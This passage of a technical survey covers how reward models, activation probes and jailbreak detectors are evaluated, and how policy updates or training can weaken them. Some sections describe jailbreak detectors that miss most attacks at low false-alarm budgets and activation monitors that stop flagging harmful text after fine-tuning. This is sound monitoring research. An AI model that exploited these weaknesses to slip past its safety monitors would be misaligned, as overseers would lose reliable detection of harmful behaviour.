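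Bulut shows how much pooling attempts across problems can distort published results. Several research groups had trained probes on a model's hidden states to predict, early in an attempt at a problem, whether the attempt would succeed, and reported AUROCs between 0.79 and 0.95. Bulut predicted the success of 192,000 attempts by DeepSeek's R1 using only the share of other attempts at the same problem that had succeeded, and reached an AUROC of 0.873. He also rebuilt one of the published probes as closely as he could. After the first four tokens (words or word fragments) of an attempt, it had a pooled AUROC of 0.849 and a within-problem AUROC of 0.496. With a probe trained specifically to separate attempts at the same problem, he found a small signal, concentrated in three problems.

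Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, found a milder version of the same pattern in the policy's own certainty about each token it writes, which many systems use as a score to pick answers. They tested five open models on competition maths and graduate-level science questions, with 512 answers to each question. On one of their four certainty measures, a right answer outscored a wrong answer to the same question 58% of the time, and a wrong answer to a different question 80% of the time. The pooled AUROC was also 0.80, because about 99% of the pairs compared answers to different questions. For the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4, the pooled figure was 0.76 and the same-question figure was 0.50.

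Much of that advantage came from questions that a model always or never answered correctly. Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with mixed results and compared each question's average certainty with its success rate. The cross-question figure was then 0.67, compared with 0.62 within questions, and the confidence interval for the difference included zero. A pooled AUROC therefore depends heavily on how many very easy and very hard prompts the test set contains.

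Knowing which prompts are hard is useful for some decisions. Zhou and colleagues found that certainty near the start of an answer mainly reflected the question's difficulty, while the weaker information about correctness was concentrated near the end. They therefore used early certainty to decide how many answers to sample for a question, and late certainty to weight the answers' votes. This method reached 79.5% accuracy, compared with 78.7% for a plain majority vote over 256 answers, and generated 82% fewer tokens.

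Measuring how well a scorer ranks answers to the same prompt requires several answers per prompt. If a test set has only one, comparing answers to different prompts of equal difficulty is a partial substitute. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) does this for a method that estimates a model's confidence from its past attempts. Across all attempts, the method's AUROC was 0.08 higher than that of the model's own stated confidence. With difficulty held constant, the lead fell to 0.05, so part of it came from distinguishing hard questions from easy ones.

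### The constant that reward-model training leaves open

Conversely, a model can rank outputs well within each prompt but have a poor pooled AUROC. Reward models are especially prone to this because adding a different constant to each prompt's scores leaves the Bradley-Terry loss unchanged. *V0* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) proves for a similar loss that the gradient does not change either, so training never pushes these constants towards any particular value.

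In the two-question example, suppose a reward model gives 1 to every right answer and 0 to every wrong one. Adding or subtracting 10 on the hard question changes the pooled AUROC but not the loss:

| Scorer | Easy question: right, wrong | Hard question: right, wrong | Within-prompt AUROC | Pooled AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty only | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Reward model | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
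| Reward model, hard question −10 | 1, 0 | −9, −10 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Reward model, hard question +10 | 1, 0 | 11, 10 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

The last scorer is perfect for GRPO and best-of-n sampling but worse than guessing as a filter across prompts. A developer who compared pooled AUROCs would choose the difficulty-only scorer, which is useless for both GRPO and best-of-n.

A real reward model's constants are not arbitrary, because one network computes the scores for all prompts. They may depend on the prompt's topic or length, or happen to track its difficulty, but no training comparison corrects them. A result from Zhang and colleagues suggests that the constants carry limited information about difficulty. Zhang and colleagues gave a 72-billion-parameter maths reward model questions without answers and checked whether its scores predicted which ones a policy would solve. The AUC was between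 0.54 and 0.69 across three policies. This is weak evidence, because reward models are not trained to score bare questions.

To use a reward model's scores across prompts, a developer has to fix the constant added to each prompt's scores. Labels on single outputs can do this, and they give safety classifiers a common scale. Comparisons between answers to different prompts can also do it. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that the theory does not restrict comparisons to a single prompt. It also argues that, if answer quality follows a bell curve for each prompt, comparisons across prompts involve larger differences in quality on average, so annotators should make fewer mistakes. However, annotators then have the stranger task of judging, for example, whether a poem answers its prompt better than a piece of code answers another.

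### Ranking whole policies

A scorer that is barely better than guessing when it compares single outputs can still rank two policies correctly, because random errors average out. Suppose policy A is better than policy B, its scores average 0.1 higher, and each policy's scores have a standard deviation of 1. A single output from A then outscores one from B only 53% of the time. With 2,000 outputs from each policy, A's average is higher 99.9% of the time.

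Averaging does not remove an error that affects all of one policy's outputs. If the scorer favours policy B's writing style by 0.2 points, B's average will be higher 99.9% of the time, and collecting more outputs will make the wrong result look more certain. A scorer with this bias can still rank a single policy's answers to a prompt well, because those answers tend to share the same style.

Zhang and colleagues measured two kinds of ranking in V0, a model that predicts whether a policy will answer a question correctly. V0 receives the question and a context, which lists the policy's results on earlier questions. The first measure, which they call the intra-context AUC, is how well V0 ranks the questions a given checkpoint (a version of the policy saved during training) would solve above those it would fail. For the second, they fixed a question and checked whether V0 identified which of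 two checkpoints would do better on it.

A predictor could ignore the question and output the policy's overall success rate. It would rank checkpoints well, because a stronger checkpoint usually does better on any given question. But its intra-context AUC would be 0.5, since it would give every question the same score for a given checkpoint. V0 came close to this when its context was short. With only 32 earlier results, it ranked 76.5% of checkpoint pairs correctly and had an intra-context AUC of 0.538. With 512 results, the figures were 85.6% and 0.733.

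A simple baseline in the same paper had the opposite weakness. It predicted success on a question from the policy's results on that question in the previous pass through the training data. Its intra-context AUC was 0.73 to 0.86 for the three policies, but it ordered only 37% to 43% of checkpoint pairs correctly because its information was always one pass out of date.

V0 also shows the effect of the undetermined constant. When Zhang and colleagues trained it only on comparisons within a context, it ranked 61% of checkpoint pairs correctly. Adding comparisons between contexts raised this to 85%.

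The shortcut is also a risk for safety classifiers. Suppose a developer tests one on a mixture of outputs from an older, unsafe model and a newer, safer one. A classifier that responds only to the older model's style will have a high AUROC, even if it cannot separate harmful from harmless outputs within either model. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) measured a similar effect in predictions of which AI systems would solve which tasks. Assuming that all tasks were equally hard gave an AUC of 0.715, purely from differences between the systems. Giving each task the average difficulty of its benchmark raised the AUC to 0.806, although this method cannot rank tasks within a benchmark.

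Researchers often report the two kinds of ranking separately for language models that act as judges. *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost* (2025) measures how well the judge's ranking of whole models correlates with a human ranking, and also the share of single comparisons on which judge and human agree. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a paper on evaluating search systems, notes that the correlation can be misleadingly high simply because the set of systems is large and varied, even if the judge can hardly tell the best few apart. Developers usually need to compare those few, or two versions of one model. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Judging LLMs*, allowed for uncertainty about the judge's quality and found that model rankings based only on LLM judges held up on many datasets but not all.

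### Picking the best of several answers

Within-prompt ranking accuracy counts all pairs equally, while best-of-n sampling uses only the top answer. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) measured both. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in different styles, then wrote a separate prompt for each answer so that only that answer was suitable. A prompt might ask for a precise legal definition or for an explanation aimed at teenagers. The reward model should score the matching answer higher than the other three.

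The best scalar reward model (one that outputs a number directly) ordered 70.0% of the pairs correctly but picked the right answer out of four only 49.2% of the time. Guessing would give 50% and 25%. A much larger language model, prompted to rank the four answers, scored about the same, at 69.8% and 49.3%. But it gave the same ranking for three paraphrases of a prompt only 16% of the time, compared with 58% for the scalar model.

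In a best-of-four test, the right answer has to win three comparisons, so pairwise accuracy alone doesn't determine how often it comes first. If 70% of comparisons are correct, the right answer could come first on 10% to 70% of prompts, depending on how the errors are distributed. Independent errors would give 34%. The measured 49% means that errors cluster, with several on some prompts and none on others. More candidates make the test harder because each one is another chance for a worse answer to get the top score.

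Best-of-n accuracy penalizes choosing the second-best answer as much as choosing the worst. *RMGAP* also tests whether an answer's style suits the request, using text written by language models, so its results may not apply to tests of correctness.

Averages over prompts hide further differences. *Adaptive Generate-Rank-Verify* (2026) computed a reward model's AUC separately for each problem. On coding problems the mean was 0.865, and 96% of problems were above 0.5. On maths problems the mean was 0.597, and a quarter of them had an AUC below 0.443, so wrong answers tended to score above right ones. Best-of-n sampling would probably make results worse on those problems. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) found a mean of 0.79 and a median of 0.92 over groups containing both right and wrong answers. The reward model ranked most groups very well, but a poorly ranked minority pulled the mean down.

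### Filters with a small false-alarm budget

A filter acts only on the highest scores. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 outputs are harmful. A filter that flags 5% of the harmless ones produces 495 false alarms, so even if it catches everything harmful, five in six alarms are false. At 1% there are 99 false alarms. Developers therefore set a false-positive budget $\alpha$, often 5% or 1%, and choose the threshold $\tau_\alpha$ that a share $\alpha$ of harmless outputs exceed. The *true-positive rate (TPR) at a fixed false-positive rate* is the share of harmful outputs above that threshold:

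$$\text{TPR}_\alpha = P(S > \tau_\alpha \mid \text{harmful}), \qquad P(S > \tau_\alpha \mid \text{harmless}) = \alpha.$$

AUROC averages this detection rate over all false-positive rates, while *partial AUROC* covers only the rates within the budget:

$$\text{pAUROC}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^{\alpha} \text{TPR}_u \, du.$$

With the factor $1/\alpha$, which some papers omit, a perfect filter scores 1 and random guessing scores $\alpha/2$, or 0.025 at a 5% budget. False-positive rates below 5% make up only a twentieth of the range the full AUROC covers, so a filter that catches nothing at a 5% budget can still have an AUROC as high as 0.95.

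In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) found real detectors close to this extreme. They tested four detectors that use a model's internal signals to recognise jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its safety training. They used four small chat models from 2023 and 2024 and twelve families of attack. With Llama 3, a detector called MTK had an AUROC of 0.918 on one family but caught only 0.2% of those attacks at a 5% false-positive budget. If the scores of attacks and harmless prompts had followed bell curves of equal width, the same AUROC would have meant catching about 63%.

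In 11 of the 16 combinations of detector and model, at least one sizeable attack family had an AUROC of 0.85 or more but a detection rate below 20% at the 5% budget. At the 1% budget, no internal detector caught more than 42% of attacks, averaged across families. Choosing a detector by AUROC could also mean catching fewer attacks. With Llama 3, MTK had a higher mean AUROC than a simple linear probe (0.962 against 0.938), but at the 1% budget it caught 17% of attacks and the probe caught 42%.

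Tehabsim and colleagues distinguish two reasons for low detection. In a *ranking failure*, attacks do not generally score above harmless prompts. With Llama 3, the HiddenDetect detector had an AUROC of 0.09 on the same attack family, which means that an attack scored higher than a harmless prompt in only about 9% of pairs. In an *operating-point failure*, the ranking is good overall but the attacks fall just below the threshold, as happened with MTK on Llama 3. Some harmless prompts still score above nearly all the attacks, but these ranking errors occur only at the top of the list and have little effect on AUROC.

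The remedy depends on whether the ranking or the threshold is at fault. With Llama 2, MTK caught 11% of the same family at a false-positive rate of 5.4% and all of it at 7.6%, a difference of only 11 false alarms on the 500 harmless test prompts. A developer who could accept the higher false-positive rate would only need to lower the threshold, which would not fix HiddenDetect's backwards ranking. Detection rates can change sharply with a small change in threshold, so it is worth checking nearby thresholds too.

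Changing a detector to catch one family of attacks can make it miss more of the others. The MTK detector compares each prompt with a stored collection of harmful and harmless examples. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of the harmful examples with ones resembling a family that MTK had missed. With Llama 3, detection of that family rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other eleven fell from 79% to 73%. With Mistral, the same change lowered both detection of that family and the average for the other eleven. An average over all twelve families would hide much of this.

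A threshold set on one kind of prompt can also produce too many false alarms on another. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on a curated set of harmless instructions, then applied them to prompts from real users. MTK flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the harmless ones, depending on the model. On a second set of real conversations, 19 of the 20 combinations, including a baseline that used only the text, exceeded 5%. Setting the threshold on real prompts brought false alarms back to about 5%, but with Llama 2 MTK's average detection rate fell from 97% to 57%, because the higher figure had depended on a false-alarm rate several times the stated one.

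These attackers used published prompts without adapting them to the detectors, so the detectors would probably do worse against deliberate evasion. But several of the detectors were published methods adapted to models they were not designed for, which may have made them look weaker.

### Equally good answers

AUROC compares a good output with a bad one, and most reward-model benchmarks do the same. GRPO also compares good outputs with each other, and any difference in their scores affects training.

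Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, measure this separately. Let $u$ be the true quality of an answer, in whole steps, and let $\epsilon$ be a tolerance below which a difference in reward counts as a tie. For two answers $a$ and $b$ to the same prompt,

$$\text{discriminative ability} = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \epsilon \mid u(a) > u(b)\big),$$

$$\text{specificity} = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \epsilon \mid u(a) = u(b)\big).$$

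When $\epsilon$ is 0, a reward model's accuracy over all pairs, including equally good ones, is a weighted average of the two. One example is the request "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019", which has several correct answers because the tournament has singles and doubles winners. Skywork V1, a popular reward model, gave a score of −1.3 to Novak Djokovic, who won the men's singles, and −19.3 to Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles. It scored Jack Sock, a wrong answer, slightly higher than Farah, at −18.8.

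On a benchmark of such questions, Skywork V1 had a discriminative ability of 99.2% and a specificity of 42.4%, when scores within a tenth of the prompt's score spread counted as equal. Three other reward models showed the same pattern. All four rank well by the usual measure, but they score most pairs of equally good answers differently.

A larger tolerance creates more ties but also hides some real differences. Viswanathan and colleagues use a simplified model in which each step in quality raises the reward by one unit and each answer's reward has a random error of up to half a unit either way. With a tolerance of $\epsilon$, discriminative ability for neighbouring quality levels is $1-\epsilon^2/2$, and specificity is $\epsilon(2-\epsilon)$. With no tolerance, the reward model orders every unequal pair correctly but never gives equally good answers the same score. The average of the two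 measures is highest at $\epsilon = 2/3$, where it is 5/6.

Giving equally good answers different scores does no harm in best-of-n sampling, where either answer is a fine choice, but in GRPO it can teach the policy something irrelevant. To test this, Viswanathan and colleagues trained a reward model on comparisons between answers. In 80% of the comparisons, the preferred answer was the one that followed instructions correctly. In the other 20%, both answers were equally correct and the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly". Policies trained on the model's scores learned to hedge heavily, and their instruction following improved at first but then got worse.

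The remedy replaces the raw scores with a few whole-number levels. The reward model scores each answer several times, each time with a small random part of the network switched off, and the variation shows how uncertain the score is. Answers whose scores are probably within a set distance of each other then get the same reward. In the hedging experiment, this reduced the hedging and preserved the correct behaviour. It also raised specificity for all four published reward models, with some loss of discriminative ability. For one of them, GRM, specificity rose from 41% to 79% while discriminative ability fell from 97% to 83%.

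Training on the published reward models gave encouraging but noisy results, each averaged over only three runs. In 10 of 24 comparisons, the grouped rewards produced a better policy by more than one standard deviation. Viswanathan and colleagues count the other 14 as no clear difference, including one in which the score on a maths test fell from 51.6% to 33.4% because a single run collapsed. In another comparison, the policy trained on GRM's raw scores got 39.5% on that test and the policy trained on the grouped scores got 45.9%, both below the 47.2% the model scored before this training.

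The table gives a suitable metric for each use, and one that can look good when the scorer is unsuitable.

| Use of the score | Metric to use | Metric that can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Training with GRPO | Within-prompt AUROC or ranking accuracy, plus specificity for equally good answers | Pooled AUROC |
| Best-of-n sampling | Share of prompts on which the best answer gets the top score, at the n in use | Accuracy over all pairs |
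| Review queue across prompts | Share of harmful outputs among those that reviewers have time to read | Within-prompt ranking accuracy |
| Filter with few false alarms | TPR at the false-positive budget, or partial AUROC, for each type of harm, with false alarms measured on real traffic | Full AUROC, or a threshold set on curated prompts |
| Choosing between policies | Agreement with reference labels on which of several similar policies is better | Correlation over a large and varied set of policies |

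## Why a change in the policy can weaken ranking while averages hold

Razin and colleagues define a reward model's accuracy relative to a stated distribution of output pairs. A new policy brings a new distribution, so accuracy can fall even if the scorer is unchanged. The new outputs may be closer together in quality, or a system may have selected them by score. Their quality may no longer correlate with a shortcut such as length. If the scorer is a probe, the policy's internal activations may have changed. The average score can stay correct in all four cases, but the calibration slope and AUROC do not always change in the same way.

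### Outputs that are more alike in quality

Suppose a score is the true quality plus an independent error, $S = Q + N$. Quality and error follow bell curves with standard deviations $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_N$, and the error averages zero. The correlation between score and quality is

$$r = \frac{\sigma_Q}{\sqrt{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_N^2}}.$$

The scorer orders two random outputs correctly if the difference in their scores has the same sign as the difference in their quality. These two differences also have correlation $r$. On a plane they correspond to two directions separated by an angle of $\arccos r$, and their signs disagree only if a random point falls in one of two wedges of that angle. The chance of this is $\arccos(r)/\pi$, so

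$$\text{pairwise accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

If both standard deviations are 1, $r$ is 0.71 and the scorer orders 75% of pairs correctly. If the new policy's answers vary less, with $\sigma_Q$ = 0.3, and the error stays the same, the correlation falls to 0.29 and accuracy to 59%. The average score still equals the average quality, because the error still averages zero. The calibration slope, which equals $r^2$ here, falls from 0.50 to 0.08, since nearly all the variation in the scores is now error.

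When a policy's answers become more similar in quality, the scorer has smaller differences to detect even if it judges each answer as well as before, so a lower AUROC is not by itself evidence of a worse scorer. Training can easily narrow the spread of quality, because a policy that has learned to avoid bad answers writes mostly good ones. In Bai and colleagues' data, the scorer's agreement with crowdworkers fell from 74% on the early model's answers to 67% on the later policies' answers. If the crowdworkers always chose correctly, a 37% drop in the ratio of quality spread to scorer error would explain the whole fall. A narrower spread or a larger error could equally well have caused that drop.

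### A worse scorer or a harder set of outputs

In the formula above, accuracy depends only on the ratio of the two standard deviations. If the spread of quality had stayed at 1 and the error had grown to 3.3, accuracy would also have fallen to 59%. To tell these cases apart, a developer can compare pairs with the same difference in quality. For a difference of $d$, the chance of a correct order is

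$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{d}{\sigma_N\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The spread of quality does not appear. With the original error, the scorer is right on 76% of pairs that differ by 1, whichever policy wrote them. With the larger error, it is right on 58%.

Only about 2% of the new policy's pairs differ in quality by 1 or more, so it is easier to match old pairs to the new ones than the reverse. The developer draws pairs from the old policy whose quality differences are distributed like the new policy's. An unchanged scorer also gets 59% of these old pairs right, while a scorer that has become worse gets more of the old pairs right than the new ones.

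Errors in the reference labels can distort this comparison. Suppose the expert's ratings also have errors, with a standard deviation of 0.5. When two answers differ by 1 in the ratings, their true difference averages 0.8 for the old policy but only 0.26 for the new one, because more of the measured difference is the expert's error. The scorer would then look worse on the new pairs even if it had not changed. Averaging several experts' ratings reduces the problem.

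Medical statisticians face the same question when they test a risk model on patients from another hospital. *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models* (Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg, 2016) reports two relevant simulations. In the first, the new patients varied less, and AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.88 even though the model's predictions were still correct. In the second, the patients varied more, but the risk factor had become a weaker predictor. AUROC stayed at 0.92, while a correct model would have reached 0.96, so AUROC can remain stable even when a scorer has become worse.

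Nieboer and colleagues compared the expected value, the implied AUROC, with the AUROC measured on observed outcomes. They also tested a method based only on the change in AUROC. It raised an alarm in up to 39% of samples when the model was still correct, and in 3% or fewer when the model was no longer correct.

They then took a model that predicts death after brain injury, which had an AUROC of 0.71 in the trial used to build it, and applied it to 14 other studies. In one study AUROC fell to 0.68, close to the 0.69 expected for patients so similar to one another. In another it rose slightly, to 0.72, but those patients varied so much that a correct model would have reached 0.77. In eight of the 14 studies, wrong coefficients substantially affected the result.

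The drop can also be split into a part due to a different mix of patients and a part due to wrong predictions, as van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (2019) did for a similar model. The implied AUROC was 0.85 at the European centres that supplied the model's data and 0.83 at centres elsewhere, so the mix of patients accounted for 0.02 of the drop. It fell to 0.78 when the researchers corrected the predictions with an intercept and slope fitted to the new patients, so wrong predictions accounted for the other 0.05.

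This medical method and the matched-pairs test can give different results. When quality varies less, the scorer with $S = Q + N$ passes the matched-pairs test because it detects a given difference in quality as well as before. It fails the medical test because its scores still vary widely but are now only weakly related to quality. A developer needs the matched pairs to decide whether the scorer has deteriorated, and the slope and implied AUROC to decide whether a score of 0.9 still means what it did.

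A formula in Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, shows what the loss costs a system that picks the better of two answers. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in quality between the answers, and $q$ the chance that the judge prefers the better one. The average gain in quality over a single answer is

$$\text{gain} = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}|\Delta|}_{\text{spread of quality}} \times \underbrace{\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[|\Delta|\,(q-\tfrac{1}{2})\big]}{\mathbb{E}|\Delta|}}_{\text{ranking skill}}.$$

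The gain is zero if the answers don't differ in quality or the judge can't rank them, and negative if the judge tends to prefer the worse answer. In the bell-curve example, narrowing the spread of quality from 1 to 0.3 reduces the gain from 0.40 to 0.05, about an eighth of its old value. The gain shrinks more than the spread because the "ranking skill" also falls, from 0.35 to 0.14, although the judge is unchanged. Smaller differences in quality are harder to detect, so ranking skill depends on the outputs as well as the judge.

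### Selection by score

Best-of-n sampling can weaken ranking without disturbing calibration at all. Suppose a system decides which outputs to keep using only their scores. Two outputs with the same score then have the same chance of selection, whatever their quality. Among the selected outputs with score $s$, quality is therefore distributed exactly as it was among all outputs with score $s$:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid S=s,\ \text{selected}] = \mathbb{E}[Y \mid S=s] = s.$$

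A fully calibrated scorer stays calibrated, with a calibration slope of 1. But the selected scores bunch together near the top, which can lower AUROC because a calibrated scorer's AUROC depends on how far apart its scores are.

The calibrated scorer from the earlier example has five equally common scores and an AUROC of 0.82. If its score is now the chance that an answer is correct, about 97% of the answers selected by best-of-16 sampling have the top score, 0.9. Exactly 90% of those are correct, so ECE is still 0, but AUROC among the selected answers is 0.53.

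For scores and quality that follow bell curves, measure both in standard deviations. Quality given the score is then $Q = rS + \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is independent variation with a standard deviation of 1. Selection changes the variance of the scores from 1 to $v_n$, the variance of the largest of $n$ standard normal values, and leaves $\varepsilon$ alone. The correlation among the winners is therefore

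$$r_n = \frac{r\sqrt{v_n}}{\sqrt{r^2 v_n + 1 - r^2}}.$$

With $n$ = 100, $v_n$ is about 0.184. If $r$ was 0.7 before selection, it is 0.39 among the winners:

| Answers per prompt | Variance of the winning score | Correlation with quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| 16 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.18 | 0.39 |

Pairwise accuracy falls from 75% to about 62% at $n$ = 100, while the winners' average quality rises by 1.76 standard deviations, matching the calibrated prediction $rS$. These figures are derived rather than measured, and they apply to comparisons between winners from prompts of similar difficulty.

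The result also requires scores to be calibrated on each kind of prompt separately. Suppose half the prompts are easy and half hard. On easy prompts, half the answers score 0.9, and 91% of those are correct. On hard prompts, one answer in 100 scores 0.9, and only 40% of those are correct. Over all answers, a score of 0.9 is perfectly calibrated, because almost all the answers with that score are to easy prompts. With best-of-100, though, 63% of the hard prompts also have a winner that scores 0.9, so only 71% of the winners with that score are correct.

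A safety filter selects by score too. If it blocks every output with a harm score above 0.6, the calibrated scorer's AUROC on the remaining outputs is 0.71 instead of 0.82. An auditor who samples only outputs that passed the filter would underestimate how well the scorer ranks.

In an idealised form, reinforcement learning is another kind of selection by score. A common version of it rewards high scores and penalises distance from the original policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) note in *Reward Bias Substitution*, the best policy under that objective is

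$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(R(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Answers to the same prompt with the same reward $R$ gain or lose probability by the same factor, so quality given the score does not change within a prompt. Whether ranking suffers depends on the shape of the score distribution. A bell curve moves upwards without narrowing, and ranking is unaffected. Scores with a ceiling bunch together below it. With the five-score scorer and $\beta$ = 0.1, AUROC falls to 0.62.

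Real training does not adjust each answer's probability separately, so it follows the formula only approximately. Even exact selection moves the policy to scores where developers have had little chance to check calibration. The average best-of-100 winner scores 2.5 standard deviations above the old mean, a level that only about 6 in every 1,000 of the old policy's outputs reach.

### Outputs that break a shortcut

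If an easily measured feature such as length goes along with quality in the old policy's outputs, a scorer can learn to rely on it. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) plots a reward model's scores for 4,000 outputs against their lengths and finds a strong correlation. If longer answers are better on average, a scorer that relies on length can be calibrated and rank fairly well. It does worse when the policy starts to write long answers that are no better.

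Statisticians call a change in the inputs *covariate shift* if the right label for each input stays the same. It does little damage to a scorer that is right about every output. A *misspecified* scorer cannot represent true quality exactly, so training gives it the best approximation for the old outputs, which is not the best one for the new outputs. More data from the old policy does not fix this problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) treats it as a cause of over-optimisation.

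The effect on the average depends on how the errors combine. Let $e = S - Y$ be the error on an output, positive if the score is too high. Then

$$\text{mean score} - \text{mean label} = \mathbb{E}[e], \qquad \text{calibration slope} = 1 - \frac{\text{Cov}(S,e)}{\text{Var}(S)}.$$

The mean is the average error, and the slope shows whether high-scoring outputs have larger errors than low-scoring ones. A policy shift can change either without changing the other.

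Suppose a scorer gives every long answer 0.8 and every short answer 0.2. The table shows its results on 100 answers from an old policy and from four possible new ones.

| Policy | Long answers (correct) | Short answers (correct) | Mean score | Share correct | Slope | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy | 50 (40) | 50 (10) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Length unrelated to correctness | 50 (25) | 50 (25) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
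| Trained to pad its answers | 90 (45) | 10 (5) | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Longer answers that are better | 90 (72) | 10 (2) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 1 | 0.64 |
| Harder questions | 50 (30) | 50 (0) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.86 |

When length is unrelated to correctness, the scorer overrates long answers by 0.3 on average and underrates short ones by the same amount. There are equally many of each, so the errors cancel and the mean is right, but the scores have become useless for ranking. With padding, the errors are the same size, but 90 of the 100 answers are overrated, so the mean score is 0.24 too high. The policy with longer, better answers has only undergone selection by score. On harder questions, the mean is badly wrong, but the ranking is better than before. An alarm based on the mean would miss the policy whose answer length is unrelated to correctness and go off for the one with harder questions.

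Scoring errors are less likely to cancel out in the average when a policy trains on the scorer's own scores, because training favours overrated outputs and pushes the mean up. They are more likely to cancel out when the policy changes for another reason, such as a developer replacing it with a new model or training it on a different reward.

Some rewards have a fixed average. In Motwani and colleagues' method, a judge compares each answer with the others in its group, and the reward is the share of comparisons the answer wins. Every comparison has one winner, so the average reward is always one half. They count this as a strength, since the policy cannot push the average up by exploiting the judge. But the average also stays at one half if the judge can no longer rank the answers, so monitoring it would not reveal the problem.

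Errors can also cancel across prompts. Lamparth and colleagues tested a published correction meant to stop reward models from favouring long answers. On one set of prompts, it cut the average strength of the correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across five reward models. But among answers to the same prompt, four of the five now favoured shorter ones, and for three of them the correlation was stronger than before.

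*Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, by Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), contains a case in which ranking failed before the average did. Lin and colleagues trained a policy to propose changes to how other language models are trained. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol scored each proposal by predicting how much it would help, based on the records of 100 real experiments. They then ran experiments on proposals from several stages of the policy's training to measure how much the changes helped.

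The scorer ordered 72% of proposals for the same task correctly at step 16, but only 37% at step 128, which is worse than guessing. It placed 78% of proposals on the correct side of their group's average at step 16 and 52% at step 64. Its overestimate of the average benefit rose sharply only after step 64. One cause was a change to the number of tokens per update, for which the scorer had no records. The scorer predicted a clear benefit, but the change was harmful. By step 64, the policy included this change in 79% of its proposals for one family of models, up from about 30%.

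To check whether the proposals had simply become harder to rank, Lin and colleagues did a second run in which they periodically tested some of the current policy's highest-scoring proposals and added the results to the scorer's records. They then scored the same proposals from this run twice, once with the original records and once with the updated ones. At step 96, accuracy was 46% with the original records and 61% with the updated ones. Because the proposals were identical, the difference must come from the scorer. This comparison doesn't require matching proposals for quality, but it does require a second, updated scorer.

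### New activations for the same text

An activation probe can fail even on text it has scored correctly before, because further training changes the policy's activations. A simple probe computes $s = w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the list of activations and $w$ and $b$ are fixed. Suppose an update changes the activations to approximately

$$h' = Mh + c,$$

where $M$ rotates or stretches them and $c$ shifts them all by the same amount. The probe's new score is $w \cdot Mh + w \cdot c + b$.

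If the update only shifts all activations by the same vector $c$, every score changes by $w \cdot c$, so the order and AUROC stay the same. The mean and any fixed threshold, however, are now wrong. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes a similar failure. During fine-tuning, a fixed probe's average score fell for both harmful and harmless texts until the probe no longer flagged any harmful text, although the two classes remained separable.

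A rotation can do the reverse. Suppose there are equally many harmful and harmless texts, whose average activations lie 2 units apart along the direction the probe reads. Within each class, activations vary with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. If an update rotates everything around the overall centre by an angle $\theta$, the probe sees only the part of the separation that still lies along its own direction:

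$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\sqrt{2}\,\cos\theta\right).$$

AUROC is 0.92 before the update, 0.76 after a rotation of 60 degrees and 0.50 after 90 degrees. The average raw score stays the same because the centre does not move. The slope also falls, reaching 0 at 90 degrees.

Even without such symmetry, the average is a weak signal when harm is rare. If 1% of texts are harmful and their average score falls from 0.9 to 0.05, the overall average falls by less than 0.01.

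Real updates seem to combine these effects. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. A correction of the form $Mh + c$, fitted by running the same texts through both versions of the model, restored their performance in all nine cases. A rotation alone recovered only about half of the lost performance. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), retraining probes on the new activations recovered most of the loss, so the information is usually still in the activations but has moved away from the direction the old probe uses.

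The type of update also matters. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 256 examples of refusals lowered the performance of fixed probes by 8.1 points. Quantisation, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, did not cause a comparable drop on its own.

A developer can isolate this problem by running the original labelled texts through the updated policy and scoring them again. The texts and labels are the same, so any fall in AUROC comes from the changed activations rather than harder outputs. A classifier that reads only the text would give the same scores as before. The test does not measure ranking on the new policy's own outputs, which may also be more similar to each other, selected by score, or unlike anything in the training data.

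## What has been measured in reward models

To find out whether a policy shift has damaged a reward model's ranking ability, researchers need reference labels for the new policy's outputs and need to report the order of the scores separately from their level. Few studies do both. Many track averages over a training run, and others measure ranking and calibration on a fixed benchmark, where the policy does not change.

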